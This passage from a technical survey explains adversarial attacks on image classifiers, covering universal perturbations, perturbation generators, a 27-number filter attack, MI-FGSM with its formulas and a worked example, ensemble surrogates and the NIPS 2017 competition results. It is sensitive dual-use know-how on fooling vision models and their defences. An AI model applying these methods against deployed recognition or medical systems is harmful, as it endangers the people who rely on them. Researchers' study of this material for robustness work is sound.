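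To get one pattern for many images, they added up the effect over 64 photographs and solved the problem with a version of the power method:

1. Start with some pattern δ.
2. Multiply it by each photograph's Jacobian, which gives the expected changes in activations.
3. Raise each change to the ninth power, so that the largest ones dominate.
4. Multiply the results by the transposed Jacobians to get back to pixel values, and add them up over the photographs.
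5. Keep only the sign of each pixel value, and go back to step 2 until the pattern settles.
6. Multiply the final pattern by the budget of 10.

The full matrix for one early layer of VGG-19 would take about 30 terabytes, so the program computes only the matrix's products with vectors. When the program uses a single photograph and the loss instead of the layer, it produces the FGSM perturbation.

The best patterns changed the predicted labels of 60% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images for VGG-19, 52% for VGG-16 and 44% for ResNet-50. Using a lower power in step 3 raised the rate for VGG-19 to about 63%. A pattern computed from only 16 photographs changed 56% of the labels, whereas the label-flipping algorithm changed roughly 20% using 128. The small number of photographs needed is the best evidence for this account, because a direction shared by 16 photographs also works on most of the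 validation images.

We can expect shared directions near the input because, before the first ReLU, the Jacobian consists of the filters' weights and is the same for every image. In later layers the image matters more, because it determines which filters are active. Consistent with this, Khrulkov and Oseledets found that layers near the input tended to give better patterns. Many of these patterns looked like dense sets of edges and resembled pictures that other researchers had computed to excite the first filters of GoogLeNet. The pattern from VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 60% of the time and ResNet-50 47% of the time, more often than those networks' own patterns did.

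The amount of amplification in a layer is a poor guide to the damage, because a large change in one layer matters only if later layers respond to it. In VGG-16, one layer had a singular value of 6,283 and another had 1,166, but their patterns fooled the network at almost the same rate, 50% and 52%. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that singular values work better for comparing networks, with larger values in the networks that are easier to fool. This holds for the VGG networks against ResNet-50, but it is less clear between VGG-16 and VGG-19. In all four layers for which they list values for both, the value in VGG-16 is 1.5 to 2 times as large, yet the best pattern for VGG-19 did more damage.

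Mopuri and colleagues attacked a hybrid network whose first layers are a scattering transform, a fixed mathematical transform that can't amplify changes to its input. Patterns computed on VGG-13 and ResNet-18 fooled the hybrid on 25 to 39% of images and ordinary networks on 35 to 61%, an average gap of about 13 points. Removing amplification from the first layers seems to help, but much of the vulnerability remains. Part of the gap may also come from the hybrid's unfamiliar design, since they computed no patterns on the hybrid itself.

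*A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* describes a geometric version of the same idea. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attributed universal perturbations to a small subspace of directions that cross the boundary between labels near most images, and later argued that the boundaries' curvature makes this possible.

### The perturbation as the dominant feature

A different explanation starts from the label scores. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) gave a network an image, a perturbation and their sum, and recorded the scores for all 1,000 labels each time. They then calculated whether the image's scores or the perturbation's scores correlated more closely with those of the sum.

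The first test of the method used pairs of ordinary photographs laid over each other. In one pair, the network's scores for the combined image had a correlation of 0.88 with its scores for one photograph and 0.19 with its scores for the other, and the network gave the combined image the first photograph's label. In 445 of 1,000 pairs, the combined image had the same label as one of its two photographs, and in 96% of those 445 pairs, that photograph had the higher correlation.

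When Zhang and colleagues added ordinary noise to a photograph, the network's scores for the sum stayed close to its scores for the photograph alone, with a correlation of 0.91. When they instead added a universal perturbation designed to make VGG-19 classify images as "sea lion", the scores for the sum followed those for the perturbation, and their correlation with the photograph's scores was close to zero. They conclude that the perturbation is the feature and that the image behaves like noise added to it. The effect was weaker for an untargeted universal perturbation and absent for a perturbation fitted to a single image, which had little influence by itself and worked only in combination with that image.

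If the image is only background, the choice of photographs for computing the pattern should hardly matter. Zhang and colleagues computed targeted patterns for GoogLeNet on four image collections. Averaged over eight target labels, the patterns changed 77.7% of labels when computed with ImageNet photographs, 76.8% and 76.7% with two collections of everyday objects, and 76.4% with a collection of scenes.

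Switching to scene photographs from Places-205 ruined the label-flipping pattern for GoogLeNet but had almost no effect on Zhang and colleagues' pattern. The label-flipping algorithm depends on decision boundaries near particular photographs, whereas Zhang and colleagues raised one label's score on batches of 32 photographs at a time, which favors a pattern that works on any background. The sensitivity to the dataset therefore seems to come from the algorithm, so the Places-205 result may not apply to universal perturbations in general.

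However, the comparison of images with noise is limited. Plain white images and Gaussian noise gave worse patterns than photographs did, so something about photographs must matter, even if the objects in them do not.

It is also unclear what kind of feature the perturbation contains. If it had the general features of a sea lion, other networks should also classify the perturbed images as sea lions. The perturbation made for VGG-16 changed 36.7% of ResNet-152's labels, but ResNet-152 classified only 0.01% of the images as sea lions. Even VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16, did so for only 13.7%. The perturbation's ability to change labels therefore transfers between networks much better than its ability to produce a specific label.

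Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, found the same mixture of recognisable shapes and weak general content. They used ten broad groups of ImageNet labels and a small network, ResNet-18. When magnified, their targeted universal patterns contained bird heads, cat faces and outlines of cars, and these recognisable parts accounted for most of their effect. The patterns also kept some of their effect when shifted, as one would expect of a feature that sliding filters can detect anywhere. Perturbations fitted to single images did no better than chance after a shift of more than eight pixels.

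To measure how much useful information the patterns contain, Park and colleagues used a test from earlier work on adversarial examples. They assigned each training image a random label, perturbed the image towards that label, and trained a new network on the perturbed images and their random labels. Since the labels were unrelated to the original images, the network could learn only from the perturbations. They then tested it on clean images.

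The network's accuracy was 74.5% with perturbations fitted to single images and 23.2% with universal ones, where guessing would give about 10%. Accuracy mostly fell as each pattern had to work on more images: 57.1% for two images, 34.3% for 16 and 19.1% for 256. Universal patterns also transferred less well to other networks. A universal pattern may therefore look more like a bird to a person but contain less of what a new network would need to recognise birds.

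### Generators trained on comics and X-rays

An attacker can also train a network, called a generator, that takes an image and returns a perturbed version in one pass. Each image gets its own perturbation, but the generator stays the same. It can be trained on one kind of picture and then used to attack another, which is a harder test of whether the attack works on unseen data.

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, trained generators on paintings, comics and chest X-rays. Each generator's loss depends on the difference between the scores that a classifier, whose weights stay fixed, gives the perturbed and clean images. With paintings as training images and ResNet-152 as the classifier, the fooling rate on VGG-16 was 87.0% with this loss and 79.2% with a loss that ignores the clean image.

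In the hardest test, the generators were trained against CheXNet, which detects disease in chest X-rays, and then used to attack ImageNet networks. With a perturbation budget of 10, the comics generator fooled DenseNet-121 on 31.8% of photographs. The X-ray generator fooled it on 20.5%, hardly better than the 17.1% for Gaussian noise. On VGG-19, the X-ray generator beat noise by more, 40.8% to 23.6%.

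Nakka and Salzmann (2021), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, got much higher fooling rates by leaving out the label scores. Their generator is trained to move the activations of one middle layer as far as possible from their values for the clean image. The table shows average fooling rates on ImageNet photographs over five networks, again with a budget of 10. The first column of results includes cases where the generator had trained on the attacked network.

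| Generator's training images | Trained against ImageNet classifiers | Trained against the X-ray classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 89.4% | – |
| Comics | 90.8% | 70.3% |
| Paintings | 87.8% | 70.7% |
| Chest X-rays | 62.0% | 60.4% |

Training the generator on comics or paintings worked about as well as training it on real photographs, while training it on X-rays did 27 points worse. Nakka and Salzmann attribute this to the filters that each kind of picture activates. In a middle layer of DenseNet-121, the channels that respond most to ImageNet photographs matched those for paintings more closely than those for X-rays. A generator trained only on X-rays therefore learns little about disrupting the filters that matter for photographs.

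The results against the X-ray classifier suggest that its filters resemble those of networks trained on everyday photographs. Nakka and Salzmann argue that early filters detect colours and edges, middle ones detect textures that are useful for many tasks, and late ones detect objects. But the resemblance may simply come from pretraining. Rajpurkar and colleagues, who introduced CheXNet in 2017, started from weights already trained on ImageNet. If the copies in these experiments started the same way, some of their filters may have changed little since the ImageNet training.

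The advantage of the earlier loss also disappeared in this setting. In Nakka and Salzmann's tests against the X-ray classifier, it averaged 50.0%, below an ordinary label-based loss (59.0%) and their own loss (68.5%). They measured 48.1% for it on DenseNet-121 with comics, where Naseer and colleagues had reported 31.8%, so here too the set-up makes a large difference.

The perturbations also transferred to object detection. Nakka and Salzmann used generators trained on comics and ImageNet classifiers to attack four detectors on a different photo collection. With a perturbation budget of 16, the detectors' average precision score fell from 62.7 to 10.0. Adversarial training gave uneven protection. The attack raised the error rate of a group of adversarially trained Inception-type networks by an average of 33.7 points. It raised the error rate of a ResNet-50 trained on images from an iterative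 attack by only 3.3 points, but that network already misclassified more than half of the clean images.

### An attack with 27 numbers

These generators have millions of weights. In *Almost for Free*, Warnecke and Rieck (2026) asked how little an attacker needs, and replaced the generator with a single 3 by 3 block of weights for each colour, 27 numbers in all. They call it an adversarial image filter, but it is an image-processing kernel, like those that photo software uses to blur or sharpen, and not one of the network's filters. The attacker slides it over the picture and adds the output to the picture as the perturbation, then feeds the result to the network.

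They began with a standard edge-detecting kernel and subtracted its output from the pictures, which fooled VGG-13 on 27% of them. They then learned the kernel's weights by gradient descent, using a network's loss and 100 photographs, which raised the rate to 56%. Across networks and settings, they report success rates of 30 to 80% in the abstract and 45 to 94% in the introduction.

Warnecke and Rieck used strong perturbations. They fixed the strength with a measure from image compression, and their main setting corresponds to a root mean square change of 25.5 on the scale of 0 to 255. A budget of 10 allows a root mean square change of at most 10, so their success rates are not comparable with the fooling rates above.

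The learned weights are easier to interpret than a full pattern. One kernel for ResNet-50 has −1 in the centre, about 0.8 on the four sides and about −0.5 in the corners. On an evenly coloured patch, the nine weights almost cancel, summing to 0.1. On a checkerboard of single pixels, their contributions all have the same sign and add up to a magnitude of 6.3. The kernel therefore barely responds to smooth areas but reacts strongly to the finest texture in the picture.

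Such a small kernel can hold little that is specific to one network, and it transferred well. At the main strength, the kernel from VGG-13 worked about as well on ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 as those networks' own kernels did. At a lower strength, with a larger kernel of 5 by 5, 39% of the successful attacks on ResNet-50 produced the label "window screen". A window screen is a fine mesh, so the network may be classifying the added texture as an object, much as the dominant-feature account would predict. Warnecke and Rieck tested on new photographs of the same general kind as ImageNet's, so their results don't show whether the kernels work on other image domains.

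### Natural images that over-excite a network

Unusually strong activations can occur without an attacker. Researchers call an image out-of-distribution if it differs in kind from a network's training images, for instance because it shows something the network has no label for. *ReAct* (2021) compares the activations that out-of-distribution and familiar images produce in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, measured in the last layer before the label scores. The out-of-distribution images came from iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs.

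The average activation was nearly the same across units for familiar images. It varied much more for unfamiliar ones, and some units had sharply higher averages, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also describes. These strong activations feed into the label scores, so the network can be very confident about an image of something it never learned to name. *ReAct* caps every activation in this layer at a fixed maximum, which makes it easier to separate the two kinds of image by the network's confidence.

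A filter that fires strongly on the wrong input is not by itself a sign of tampering. In the examples that Khrulkov and Oseledets give, the perturbed images mostly received their wrong labels with low confidence, so a detector that looks for overconfident answers could miss them. VGG-16, for instance, correctly labelled a picture of mashed potato with a probability of 53.9%, but labelled the perturbed version a cabbage with 29.4%. A cap on activations leaves the earlier layers unchanged, and an attacker who knows the cap can include it in the network when computing the gradient.

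## How momentum changes an iterative attack

The universal patterns in the last two sections work on many images. FGSM and I-FGSM fit each perturbation to one image, and the harder test for them is whether that perturbation also fools a different network. I-FGSM often does worse than FGSM on this test. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reported this weakness and concluded that single-step attacks were the best choice for an attacker who cannot see inside the target network.

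Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, described the problem in terms of underfitting and overfitting. A model underfits when it is too simple to capture its training data, and overfits when it captures chance patterns in those data that do not recur elsewhere. In their analogy, the attacker trains a perturbation, the surrogate networks are the training data, and transfer is success on new data.

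FGSM underfits because it computes the whole perturbation from one gradient. With a maximum perturbation of 16, it fooled the surrogate Inception-v3 on only 72.3% of images.

I-FGSM overfits because each step goes in the direction that is estimated to raise the loss most right away. It can therefore reach a local maximum (a point where the loss is higher than anywhere nearby) that exists in the surrogate but not in other networks. Networks trained for the same task have similar boundaries between labels, but each also has small regions around an image where it gives wrong labels and the others don't.

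### MI-FGSM line by line

Dong and colleagues' remedy was momentum, which Boris Polyak had introduced in 1964 to speed up optimisation. Their attack, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total g of past gradients. It starts with g₀ = 0 and x₀ = x, and sets the step size to α = ε/T, where T is the number of steps. Each step then applies two formulas:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

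In words:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
2. Divide this gradient by its L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The absolute values now add up to 1.
3. Multiply the running total by the decay factor μ and add the normalised gradient.
4. Move every pixel value by α, up or down according to the sign of its entry in the running total.

With α = ε/T, the image stays within the budget without clipping. Each step needs one gradient, as in I-FGSM, so momentum adds almost no overhead beyond the memory for g.

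The division in step 2 keeps large gradients from outweighing small ones in the running total. Dong and colleagues included it because they noticed that the size of the gradient varied from step to step. I-FGSM doesn't need the division because taking the sign discards the gradient's size.

One reason to normalise the gradients is that those from late steps could otherwise outweigh the early ones. The usual loss, cross-entropy, equals −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. Its derivative with respect to that label's raw score has size 1 − p. If p is 99% before the attack, this factor is 0.01. Once the attack has pushed p down to 1%, the factor is 0.99, or 99 times as large. Dong and colleagues used the L1 norm but considered any other norm suitable.

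### Two pixels over three steps

Suppose that an image has only two pixel values, the budget is 12, and the attack takes three steps of 4. The surrogate's normalised gradients are (0.6, 0.4), (0.7, −0.3) and (0.7, 0.3), and μ is 1. (In a real attack, the two methods would get different gradients once their images differed. The example keeps them equal for simplicity.)

| Step | Normalised gradient | I-FGSM moves by | Running total g | MI-FGSM moves by |
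|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (+4, +4) | (0.6, 0.4) | (+4, +4) |
| 2 | (0.7, −0.3) | (+4, −4) | (1.3, 0.1) | (+4, +4) |
| 3 | (0.7, 0.3) | (+4, +4) | (2.0, 0.4) | (+4, +4) |
| Total change | | (+12, +4) | | (+12, +12) |

I-FGSM moves the second pixel forward, back and forward again, so the pixel ends at a third of its budget. MI-FGSM moves it forward three times and uses the whole budget, because the 0.4 from the first step outweighs the −0.3 from the second.

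In the second step, MI-FGSM moves the second pixel against the current gradient. Based on that gradient, I-FGSM's step should raise the surrogate's loss by 4 × (0.7 + 0.3) = 4 units, and MI-FGSM's by only 4 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 1.6. With momentum, the predicted immediate gain on the surrogate is thus 60% smaller, but the step follows a direction that has worked well over several steps.

Without normalisation, a single large gradient can outweigh the others. If the second gradient in the example were ten times as large, the running total for the second pixel would go from 0.4 to −2.6 and then to −2.3. The pixel would move up once and down twice, ending at −4, although two of the three gradients pointed towards an increase.

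### The decay factor

When μ is 0, the running total g contains only the current gradient, and MI-FGSM is the same as I-FGSM. When μ is 1, g is the sum of all normalised gradients so far. Values in between give recent gradients more weight. At the tenth step, the first gradient still has 39% of the newest one's weight if μ is 0.9, the usual value in Adam, but only 0.2% if μ is 0.5. In the two-pixel example, the second pixel turns back at step 2 unless 0.4μ exceeds 0.3, which requires μ to be above 0.75.

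When μ is above 1, old gradients count for more than new ones. With μ = 2, the first gradient has 512 times the weight of the tenth. If μ grew without limit, the first gradient would determine every sign, so all ten steps would go in the same direction and add up to the single step of FGSM. The attack is therefore I-FGSM when the decay factor μ is zero, and it approaches FGSM as μ goes to infinity. Neither of these older attacks transfers well, so it isn't surprising that the best value of μ lies in between.

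Dong and colleagues tried values of μ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. On each of three other networks, the success rate rose to a peak near μ = 1 and then fell. They used μ = 1 in all their other experiments.

### L2 and targeted versions

MI-FGSM limits the change to each pixel value. To limit the overall length of δ instead, Dong and colleagues replaced the sign with the running total divided by its own length:

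xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · gₜ₊₁ / ‖gₜ₊₁‖₂

Each step now has length α, so the total perturbation after T steps cannot be longer than T · α = ε. MI-FGM moves each pixel value in proportion to its entry in the running total g, whereas a step that uses the sign moves every value by the same amount, even where that entry is close to zero.

The targeted version changes the formulas in the same way as targeted I-FGSM. The running total uses the gradient of J(xₜ, y*), where y* is the attacker's chosen label, and the update has a minus sign:

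xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

### The 2017 experiments

Dong and colleagues tested the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a budget of 16 and ten steps for the iterative attacks. They chose images that all seven of their networks classified correctly, so every wrong label was the perturbation's doing, and the attack success rate equals the fooling rate. Four of the networks had normal training. The other three had gone through a form of adversarial training. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the success rates were:

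| Attack | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 | Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% | 4.8% |
| I-FGSM | 100.0% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% | 4.1% |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% | 7.8% |

Adding momentum to I-FGSM more than doubled its success rate on the three normally trained target networks without lowering it on the surrogate. Dong and colleagues also used each of those three networks as the surrogate, giving twelve pairs of normally trained surrogate and target. MI-FGSM had the highest success rate in all twelve, at 1.8 to 3 times that of I-FGSM and 10 to 37 percentage points above that of FGSM.

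The rule that I-FGSM transfers worse than FGSM is less reliable. It held in ten of the twelve pairs, but I-FGSM perturbations from Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2 fooled Inception-v3 more often than FGSM perturbations did. The size of momentum's advantage also depends on the networks. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, MI-FGSM fooled VGG-16 on 57.9% of images, only 3 percentage points more than FGSM.

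The ranking was the same under the looser L2 limit. Dong and colleagues set this limit to the length of a perturbation that changes every value by 16, so some values can change by more if others change by less. When perturbations computed on Inception-v3 were tested on Inception-v4, the single-step attack succeeded on 41.0% of images, the plain iterative attack on 39.9% and MI-FGM on 67.6%.

With only one step, MI-FGSM, I-FGSM and FGSM are the same attack. As Dong and colleagues raised the number of steps to ten, I-FGSM's success on networks other than the surrogate gradually fell, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. They took this as evidence that I-FGSM overfits the surrogate and that momentum reduces this overfitting.

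In *The Power of Decaying Steps*, Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that MI-FGSM also becomes less successful as the number of steps grows, though it declines less than I-FGSM. Ten steps were too few to show this decline. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the target, I-FGSM's success rate was highest with two steps, at 37.1%, and fell to 15.5% with twenty. Tao and colleagues attribute part of the decline to using only the sign of the gradient. Near a maximum the gradient shrinks towards zero, but each step still changes every pixel value by the full α, so the image can keep jumping back and forth across the maximum.

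Dong and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between successive steps, which is 1 when two steps point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the steps move every pixel value by the same amount, the similarity is 1 minus twice the share of values that reverse direction. In the two-pixel example, half of the values reverse each time I-FGSM turns, so its similarity is 0, while MI-FGSM's is 1.

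Averaged over the 1,000 images, the similarity was higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM. This confirms that momentum steadies the direction, as expected, because most of the running total carries over from one step to the next. The result can't establish that steadiness causes the better transfer, for which Dong and colleagues offered a second explanation, that steadier steps produce larger perturbations.

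The last test used one surrogate and varied the perturbation budget from 1 to 40. The step size stayed at 1, so the iterative attacks took more steps at larger budgets. Both soon fooled the surrogate on every image, while FGSM's success on it fell at large budgets because a single gradient is unreliable over such a long step. On ResNet-152, the success rates of all three attacks rose roughly in proportion to the budget. MI-FGSM's rose fastest, so it can reach a given success rate with a fainter perturbation.

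### Attacking several networks at once

If overfitting is the problem, more training data should help, which here means more surrogate networks. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, had already attacked several networks together by averaging the probabilities they assign to each label. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits instead, the raw label scores that a network turns into probabilities in its final step:

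l(x) = w₁l₁(x) + w₂l₂(x) + … + w_K l_K(x)

Here l_k(x) is the list of logits from network k, and the weights w_k add up to 1. The attacker computes probabilities and a loss from the averaged logits and then runs MI-FGSM as if there were one network. A third option is to compute each network's loss separately and average the losses.

Dong and colleagues compared averaging logits, probabilities and losses by attacking each of the four normally trained networks in turn, using the other three as surrogates. With Inception-v3 as the target and averaged logits, I-FGSM had a success rate of 72.1% and MI-FGSM 87.9%. MI-FGSM reached 83.3% with averaged probabilities and 81.9% with averaged losses. Averaging logits also worked best for the other three targets.

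Dong and colleagues suggest that averaging logits works better because logits preserve more detail about each network's output. Another likely reason is how each method weights the networks. Suppose one network assigns the correct label a probability p of 99% and another assigns it 50%. If the attack averages losses, each network's gradient is scaled by its own 1 − p, so the second network gets 50 times the weight of the first. The attack then works mainly on the network that is already close to failing. If it averages probabilities, the factor is p(1 − p) and the ratio is about 25. If it averages logits, it computes a single probability from them, so both networks get the same factor.

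Averaging the success rates over all targets shows how much momentum and extra surrogates each contribute:

| Attack | One surrogate | Three surrogates, averaged logits |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| I-FGSM | 24.2% | 57.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 52.4% | 78.8% |

Adding two surrogates helped I-FGSM slightly more than adding momentum did. It also reversed I-FGSM's ranking against FGSM. The overfitting account predicts this reversal, because a flexible attack does badly with one surrogate but gains the most from more. Momentum still added 21 points with three surrogates, so the two remedies do not simply replace each other.

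The three adversarially trained networks were much harder to fool. They came from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), which found a flaw in the usual adversarial training procedure. A network that trains on its own single-step perturbations can learn to distort its loss so that a single gradient no longer predicts the loss well. This weakens the perturbations, so the network looks robust when it is not. Ensemble adversarial training adds perturbations computed on other, fixed networks. The network being trained cannot weaken these by distorting its own loss.

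From a single surrogate, MI-FGSM fooled these networks on 8 to 26% of images. Dong and colleagues then attacked six networks at once, with twenty steps, and tested on the adversarially trained network they had left out:

| Network left out | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, first version | 15.4% | 18.6% | 37.6% |
| Inception-v3, second version | 15.0% | 18.7% | 40.3% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 6.4% | 9.9% | 23.3% |

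Momentum again roughly doubled the success rate, but most attacks still failed, even though the six surrogates included the other two networks with the same kind of training. With the looser L2 limit, MI-FGM's success rate was 56 to 67%. But in tests by Tao and colleagues, a 2025 attack that also uses momentum fooled all three networks on over 95% of images, with ResNet-50 as its only surrogate.

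Targeted attacks transferred far less well. Liu, Chen and colleagues had found that with earlier methods, the chosen label almost never carried over to another network. Dong and colleagues tripled the budget to 48 and attacked six networks at once. MI-FGSM then produced the chosen label for 11 to 18% of images on the normally trained networks left out of the attack, about twice I-FGSM's rate or more. The rate was below 1% on the adversarially trained networks, and Dong and colleagues called success against these an open problem.

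### The NIPS 2017 competition

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a public contest that Google Brain organised at NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. Teams submitted programs for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks or defences. The organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 images that no team had seen, and randomly gave each batch of 100 images a perturbation budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16. An attack had 500 seconds per batch and could not query the defences. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences.

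Dong and colleagues' team, TSAIL, won both attack tracks. Their untargeted entry ran MI-FGSM for ten steps with μ = 1, using a weighted average of the logits from eight networks. Four of the networks were trained normally and four with some form of adversarial training. Seven had equal weights, and the eighth, an older adversarially trained Inception-v3, had a quarter as much. The entry succeeded in 78.2% of all pairings of an image with a defence, compared with 34.6% for the organisers' FGSM program.

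The targeted entry divided each gradient by its standard deviation instead of its L1 norm, then rounded the running total to whole numbers and limited these to the range from −2 to 2. Each step could therefore leave a pixel value unchanged or move it by α or 2α, whereas using the sign moves every value by the same amount.

The team had seen no transfer in its targeted attacks, so it attacked publicly available networks, expecting many defences to use them. It took forty steps against two networks for budgets below 8, and twenty steps against five networks for larger budgets. This entry scored 40.2%, compared with 36.9% for the runner-up and 20.0% for the organisers' iterative attack. Much of that success probably came from defences built on the networks the team had attacked, so the score is weak evidence of targeted transfer.

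The results give only limited support to momentum. The runner-up in the untargeted track, Sangxia Huang, scored 77.7%, only 2,514 successes behind the winner, TSAIL, out of 525,000 attempts. Huang does not mention momentum in describing the attack, which ran I-FGSM against several networks and averaged the gradients over randomly distorted copies of the image. This averaging is another way to keep a perturbation from depending on accidental details. In its worst result against any single defence, Huang's attack still succeeded on 34.1% of images, compared with 13.6% for TSAIL's.

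Huang also tested the attack on the two adversarially trained versions of Inception-v3, without using either as a surrogate, and reached 62.8% and 58.1%. Dong and colleagues reached 37.6% and 40.3% on the same two networks with momentum. The comparison somewhat favours Huang, because only the ordinary Inception-v3 had to classify the original images correctly. The two target networks may have misclassified some of them without any perturbation. Even so, random distortion seems to have been at least as useful as momentum against these networks.

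The fourth-placed team trained a network to produce perturbations directly, using neither method. Its entry scored 76.9% and took a median of 76 seconds per batch, compared with 423 for TSAIL's.

Another team, FatFingers, came third in the targeted track and found that averaging losses worked better than averaging probabilities, the reverse of Dong and colleagues' ranking for untargeted attacks. The factors from the previous section can explain the difference. In a targeted attack, p is the probability of the label the attacker wants, which is close to zero for a network that the attack has not yet fooled. Averaging losses gives that network the most weight, because the factor is 1 − p, while averaging probabilities gives it almost none, because the factor is p(1 − p).

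TSAIL also won the defence track, by putting a denoising network in front of the classifier to remove the perturbation. An ordinary denoiser learns to match the original image pixel by pixel. TSAIL got better results by training its denoiser so that the cleaned image produced the same activations in the classifier's last convolutional layer, or the same logits, as the original. This fits the finding from the VGG-16 tests that a disturbance grows from layer to layer, so a residue that hardly shows in the pixels can still be large near the output. The defence classified 95.3% of all attacked images correctly on average, but only 11.8% of those from the attack that worked best against it.

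## Why momentum helps transfer, and the methods that followed

Adding momentum to I-FGSM makes successive steps point in more similar directions, usually makes the final perturbation larger, and may lead the attack to a different kind of peak in the surrogate's loss. Any of these changes could explain why the perturbed images fool other networks more often. Researchers have built new attacks around each idea, and comparing those attacks helps distinguish between the explanations.

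### Looking ahead

If steadier steps are what matters, an attack should gain from knowing where its momentum is about to carry the image. In 2020, Lin and colleagues introduced NI-FGSM, which uses Nesterov's accelerated gradient, a refinement of momentum from 1983. MI-FGSM computes the gradient at the current image xₜ and adds it to the running total gₜ. NI-FGSM computes the gradient at the point to which the running total would carry the image:

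x̃ₜ = xₜ + α · μ · gₜ

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(x̃ₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(x̃ₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

If the momentum is about to carry the image past a peak, the gradient at x̃ₜ already points back, so the attack can slow down one step earlier.

The scale of g has no effect in MI-FGSM, which uses only the signs of g, but it matters in NI-FGSM because it affects the size of the look-ahead. A 299 by 299 picture has 268,203 colour values, so if the program divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute values, the look-ahead shifts a typical colour value by less than a ten-thousandth of one brightness level, and NI-FGSM is practically the same as MI-FGSM. If the program divides by the mean absolute value instead, the shift can reach about 14 levels by the tenth step.

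Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, asked whether the running total is the best direction in which to look ahead. They tried the previous step's gradient instead. They also tried "enhanced momentum", which averages the gradients at eleven points on a line through the current image, in the direction of the previous step's average gradient. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, a budget of 16 and ten steps, the success rates were:

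| Attack | Gradients per step | Inception-v4 | ResNet-101 | Inception-v3, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 1 | 20.3% | 16.1% | 4.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 44.5% | 36.3% | 13.4% |
| NI-FGSM | 1 | 51.9% | 41.0% | 13.4% |
| Look-ahead along the previous gradient | 1 | 60.2% | 49.0% | 14.9% |
| Enhanced momentum | 11 | 72.7% | 59.5% | 20.3% |

Looking ahead along the previous gradient alone worked better on all six target networks in the comparison than looking ahead along the running total, even though the running total is steadier because it combines all past steps. Enhanced momentum uses eleven points on a line that extends equally far ahead of and behind the current image. Five of them lie behind it, so the method's advantage can't come from looking ahead alone.

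In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested steadiness more directly. Before each step of MI-FGSM, they computed gradients at 20 images near the current one and added them up. They compared three ways of choosing these images: at random, by shifting each one in the direction of all the gradients already computed for that step (a form of momentum), or in the direction of the latest gradient only. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the average success rates on eight other networks were 63.7% with random images, 58.8% with momentum and 79.9% with the latest gradient.

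Of the three versions, the one that used momentum within each step was the steadiest, with later gradients most like the average, but it transferred worst. This rules out the idea that steadier directions always transfer better. It isn't evidence against MI-FGSM's momentum between steps, because all three versions kept it.

### Averaging over nearby images

In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) gave a different reason for using nearby images. They found that small-scale roughness in the surrogate's loss harms transfer. A single gradient follows local bumps that other networks may not share. Wu and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over noisy copies of the image, which partly cancels the bumps and preserves the broader slope.

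Roughness could also explain why transfer is lopsided. Their five-step version of I-FGSM fooled VGG-13 on 58.7% of images with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, but fooled DenseNet-121 on only 15.9% with VGG-13 as the surrogate. If transfer depended only on how similar two networks' boundaries are, the two rates should be about equal, since similarity is the same in both directions. The roughness of the surrogate's loss, however, can change depending on which network is the surrogate.

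Variance tuning, which Wang and He added to MI-FGSM in 2021, corrects each gradient by the amount V by which it differs from the average nearby:

V(xₜ) = (mean of ∇ₓJ(x′, y) over images x′ near xₜ) − ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + (∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) + V(xₜ)) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) + V(xₜ)‖₁

The image then moves by α · sign(gₜ₊₁), as before. In this form, the current gradient cancels out, leaving only the average over nearby images, so the method amounts to Wu and colleagues' averaging combined with momentum. According to *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the average comes from the previous step. In that case the cancellation is only approximate, but the image moves little between steps.

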